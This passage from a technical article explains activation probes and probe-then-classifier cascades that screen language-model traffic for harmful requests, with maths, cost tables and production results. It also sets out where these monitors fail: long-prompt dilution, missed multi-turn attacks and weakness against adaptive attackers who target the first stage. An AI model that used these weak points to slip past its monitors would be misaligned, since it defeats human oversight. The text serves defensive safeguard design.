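| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

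Attention pooling fails for nearly the same reason as the mean. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, and the probe gives each of them e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much weight as an ordinary token. The request gets 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000. In these results, the attention probe flagged no harmless long inputs and missed most of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs.

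Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each ten-token stretch of harmless text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a high score, a 10,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token one about 59% of the time. For example, the running-average probe caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged about one in seven of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

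The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two ideas. A small neural network first transforms each activation into a vector yⱼ. For each window of ten tokens ending at token t, the probe computes

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ, where αⱼ is proportional to exp(q · yⱼ),

and its score is the highest v̄ₜ in the prompt. The vectors q and v are learned, and the probe has ten such pairs. Both sums cover only the ten tokens in the window, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute the result. Averaging within the window also makes a single odd token less likely to cause a false alarm.

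Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. A developer whose prompts are all about the same length may need neither remedy. Ordinary attention probes did very well on public datasets where the training and test prompts came from the same source.

The new pooling did not fix other kinds of distribution shift. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini models in these tests were prompted rather than finetuned.

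### A loss for text that is still being written

A detector that monitors responses has to score each token as it appears, so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. But labels usually apply to whole exchanges. If an answer starts with a harmless introduction and ends with dangerous instructions, ordinary training treats the introduction as harmful too. If half of the exchanges that begin this way turn out harmful, the loss pushes the predicted probability of harm during the introduction towards 0.5.

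*Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this in two steps. Let zₜ = w · ψₜ + b be the probe's raw score at token t, where ψₜ is the joined activations from all layers. The first step averages the scores over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16.

The second step gives each position its own weight in the loss. For an exchange with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), the loss is

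L = Σₜ ωₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where CE is the cross-entropy and both sums start at token 16. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Anthropic's researchers set it to 1.

If a harmful exchange has 900 tokens with a smoothed score of −4, followed by 100 with a score of +4, the first 900 get only 0.3% of the total weight, because e⁻⁴ is much smaller than e⁴. The probe can therefore score them as harmless with almost no penalty. If a harmless exchange of 1,000 tokens has 16 with a score of +4 and the rest at −4, those 16 get 98% of the weight, so training concentrates on removing the false alarm. This suits a system in which one high score is enough to cut off the response.

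Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. Training on the highest probability so far in the exchange did worse, possibly because only one token at a time then affects the weights. At runtime, the detector replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number per conversation.

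### Training data

More precise labels reduce the need for such a loss. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to split conversations between users and AI agents into segments, each covering one request, action or explanation, and to label each segment. They trained the same probe on either these segment labels or one label per conversation. The table gives the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

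| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding conversations that contain harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per segment | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The comparison gave the same pattern at two other learning rates. A developer who only needs to know which conversations to review can therefore use conversation labels, which are much cheaper. Segment labels are worth their cost if the detector has to block a harmful step and let the model continue after a refusal.

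The amount of data a probe can use depends on its design. Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training set. Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe, which has about 350,000 weights and updates a short summary of the conversation at every token, was still improving at about a million labelled segments. With 10,000 segments, it did about as well as a simpler probe that scored each token separately, and it outperformed that probe only with more data. Labels from a stronger classifier may not help much. Anthropic's probe performed about the same when trained on probabilities from a finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 as when trained on yes-or-no labels.

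The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues included ordinary traffic, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and long conversations that seem to be heading towards an attack but never reach one. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the finetuned classifiers did, which suggests that its training data needed more such requests. Both classes should also come from the same sources where possible, since probes trained on datasets that each contain only one class can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm.

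Synthetic conversations are useful but may be too easy to classify. At a threshold intended to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the Beam probe detected 92% of harmful conversations from the researchers' synthetic campaign and 73% of those from real deployment. Its training data included both kinds, so the real conversations were probably harder. A developer who tests only on synthetic data would overestimate how well the detector will work in use.

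### Threshold

The threshold should reflect how rare harm is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on validation data. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false positive rate on harmless security questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a simpler rule for its comparisons, setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

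A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as the segment or the conversation. If a detector flags one harmless segment in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it flags about 1% of harmless conversations with 100 segments. For this reason, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless conversations flagged. They also used separate thresholds for requests and for the model's actions, because harmless requests and harmless actions had different ranges of scores.

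Counting by segment or by conversation can change the result of a comparison. With each detector set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the Beam probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while a prompted Kimi K3, a much larger language model, caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless segments, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. Counted by conversation, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, at nearly equal false positive rates. The probe's lead was clearer when the limit was 1%, where it caught 80% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 65%.

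Here again, the probe was compared with prompted models, not finetuned ones. The prompted models also did better than the probe in some other tests. On isolated cybersecurity requests, all three prompted models tested ranked the requests better than the probe did at false positive rates below 10%. On more than 3,000 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and the prompted models flagged at most 0.09%, though the prompted models scored whole sessions and the probe scored every token.

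At the same threshold, the false positive rate ranged from 0.56% on the coding sessions to 6.9% on harmless conversations from deployment. An operator should therefore set the threshold on a sample of their own traffic and set it again after each update to the monitored model.

### What a second stage does to the count

At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of the conversations it was meant to find. If an operator used a probe with the same rates to screen a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the probe would flag 43 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only one flag in 234 would be correct, so the operator could not block every flagged exchange or ask people to read them all.

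Now suppose a finetuned classifier checks what the probe flags, and that on ordinary traffic it catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it flags 39 of the 43 harmful exchanges and about ten of the 10,000 harmless ones. The operator then has about 49 flags, most of them correct.

The second stage cannot recover the 57 harmful exchanges that the probe missed, but it removes most false alarms, so the operator can lower the probe's threshold and escalate more exchanges. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in each class, a probe that catches 43% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false positive rate would catch 71% at 5.5% and 81% at 10%.

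The cost of a cascade is

cost = first stage + escalated share × second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this formula using the share of harmless exchanges that are escalated, since harmful ones are too rare to affect the total. The table counts the probe's compute as zero and the compute for running the finetuned classifier on every exchange as 100.

| System | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Cost |
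|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, flagging 1% | 43 | 10,000 | about 0 |
| Probe escalates 1% | 39 | 10 | 1 |
| Probe escalates 5.5% | 64 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Probe escalates 10% | 73 | 100 | 10 |
| Finetuned classifier on everything | 90 | 1,000 | 100 |

Escalating 5.5% of exchanges to the finetuned classifier catches about 70% as many harmful ones as running it on everything, with about a twentieth of the compute and far fewer false alarms. These figures assume that the two classifiers make errors independently, which favours the cascade. If both made mistakes on the same harmless exchanges, the cascade could flag as many as 1,000 of them. An operator should measure how much the errors overlap by running both on the same sample of traffic.

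The formula also shows why a probe makes a good first stage. Before using probes, Anthropic's researchers built a cascade from two finetuned models, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, that figure falls to about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute, which agrees with the reduction they reported.

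Cunningham and colleagues compared several first stages to run before their largest finetuned classifier. The running-average probe and the model with one retrained layer worked best, reducing compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Retraining a layer generally gave better results, but the probe was better when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the largest model's compute.

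### Sending only the uncertain cases

The first stage can also flag some prompts itself. In the Gemini cascade, the probe has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but the Gemini model can't correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

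With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The formula implies that running Flash on the prompts the cascade sent to it cost about 2% as much as running it on all the traffic. The reduction in error is less certain than the saving, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Sending more prompts to Flash than in the best setting increased the error, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the prompts it scored with confidence.

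Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worse than Flash at every cost level, so a more expensive model is not always a better second stage, at least when it is only prompted.

According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that begin with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar cascade for monitoring the company's own use of its models, in which activation probes flag cases, a model reviews them, and then an agent investigates them.

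### Combining the scores

A cascade usually discards the probe's score once the second stage takes over. *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows that keeping the score can improve the final decision. The paper compared the probe with two finetuned classifiers, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. All three were trained on the same kind of data, with thresholds set so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let fewer attacks through than the extra-small classifier and nearly matched the one built on Haiku 4.5, but it read the representations of a larger model than either.

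Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two finetuned classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two finetuned classifiers did, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes.

Suppose two classifiers each produce normally distributed scores for harmful and harmless inputs, with means three standard deviations apart. If the classifiers' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the separation by √(2/(1 + ρ)).

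| Classifier | Separation | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 3.00 | 46% |
| Average, ρ = 0.8 | 3.16 | 53% |
| Average, ρ = 0.5 | 3.46 | 65% |

Adding a slightly weaker classifier that makes different mistakes can help more than adding a stronger one that makes the same mistakes. Anthropic's researchers chose the weights for each pair of classifiers on the test set itself, which slightly favours the combinations. Equal weights worked nearly as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier, so tuning the weights this way probably made little difference to the result.

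### The cascade in production

Anthropic's final system uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to screen every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier finetuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the response together. It needs both because an answer can seem harmless until one knows what the user asked. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

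The researchers ran this system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a test on live traffic before a system takes over. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares the system with Anthropic's earlier designs.

| System | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% |
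| One finetuned classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small finetuned classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and finetuned classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4 and an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% published for the original system. Compared with the version of the older design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and the two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one. The probe therefore mainly reduced computation.

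A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

People trying to defeat the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, and no single method that worked on all the test questions. The vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four systems, but the numbers are too small to show that adding the probe made the system harder to defeat. At the rate found for the cascade of two finetuned models, that many attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time.

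A probe that needs little computation can still slow a service. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on a server with four GPUs and 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared those GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but the server then needed a fifth GPU, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth.

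### Attackers who adapt

A detector can catch nearly every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against people trying to get past it. The people who wrote the collected attacks were responding to some other defence. Once the new detector is in place, attackers can observe what it blocks and change their approach.

Much of the evidence for probes is limited because it doesn't test attackers who adapt to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Their probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt.

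Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its output. The production tests are consistent with this, but people were attacking the complete system, so the tests don't separate the probe's contribution from that of the second classifier. An attack that gets past the first stage of a cascade never reaches the second, so tests should include people who concentrate on the first stage.

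### The order of trials

The developer should first try the methods that need the least compute, because their results show whether a more compute-intensive one is likely to help. Before training anything, the developer should set aside whole datasets, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing, along with a sample of real traffic. Every trial should report the true positive rate on this held-out data at the false positive rate intended for use. Cunningham and colleagues found that performance on the training source poorly predicts performance on new attacks.

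The table gives the extra computation each method needs to run on all traffic, as a percentage of the monitored model's own computation. The figures for the retrained layer and the probe without a question are illustrative, because Cunningham and colleagues could not publish the details of their models.

| Method | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% |
| Linear probe with an appended question | 3% |
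| Last layer retrained | 4.25% |
| Finetuned smaller model | 0.6–25% |
| LP-FT or full finetuning on a copy of the whole model | about 100% |

A linear probe on a middle layer is the place to start. The developer can then try an appended question, more layers and better pooling, all on the same backbone. If the probe does well on familiar data but badly on the held-out datasets, the training data are the most likely problem, and better examples may help more than a different method. A classifier that uses only the words in the text is a useful check. If it does as well as the probe on the held-out datasets, the probe has learned little beyond vocabulary.

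If a linear probe isn't accurate enough, the next option to try is retraining a separate copy of the model's last layer. The detector still shares the frozen layers below with the monitored model, so it reuses most of the computation. Because only the copy is retrained, the model's own answers don't change. Cunningham and colleagues found that this performed nearly as well as full finetuning. They made the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of retrained layers, because the best rate depended strongly on that number.

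LP-FT is the alternative at this point if the developer can run a separate backbone. It starts finetuning from the probe the developer has already trained, so it takes little extra work to set up. Its benefits on text have been small, so the developer should use it only if it beats both the probe and ordinary finetuning on the held-out datasets.

Full finetuning is the last method to try, with a search over learning rates and several runs of each setting. A fully finetuned model takes a lot of computation to run on all traffic but is practical as a second stage. If a probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges to a finetuned copy of the entire monitored model, the copy adds about 5.5% to the computation, not much more than running a retrained last layer on every exchange. A finetuned model a quarter of that size would add about 1.4%.

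The developer should then test the chosen stages together, since a bug in the code connecting them can let through attacks both classifiers would have caught. A shadow deployment shows how much traffic the first stage escalates and how many exchanges the system would refuse.
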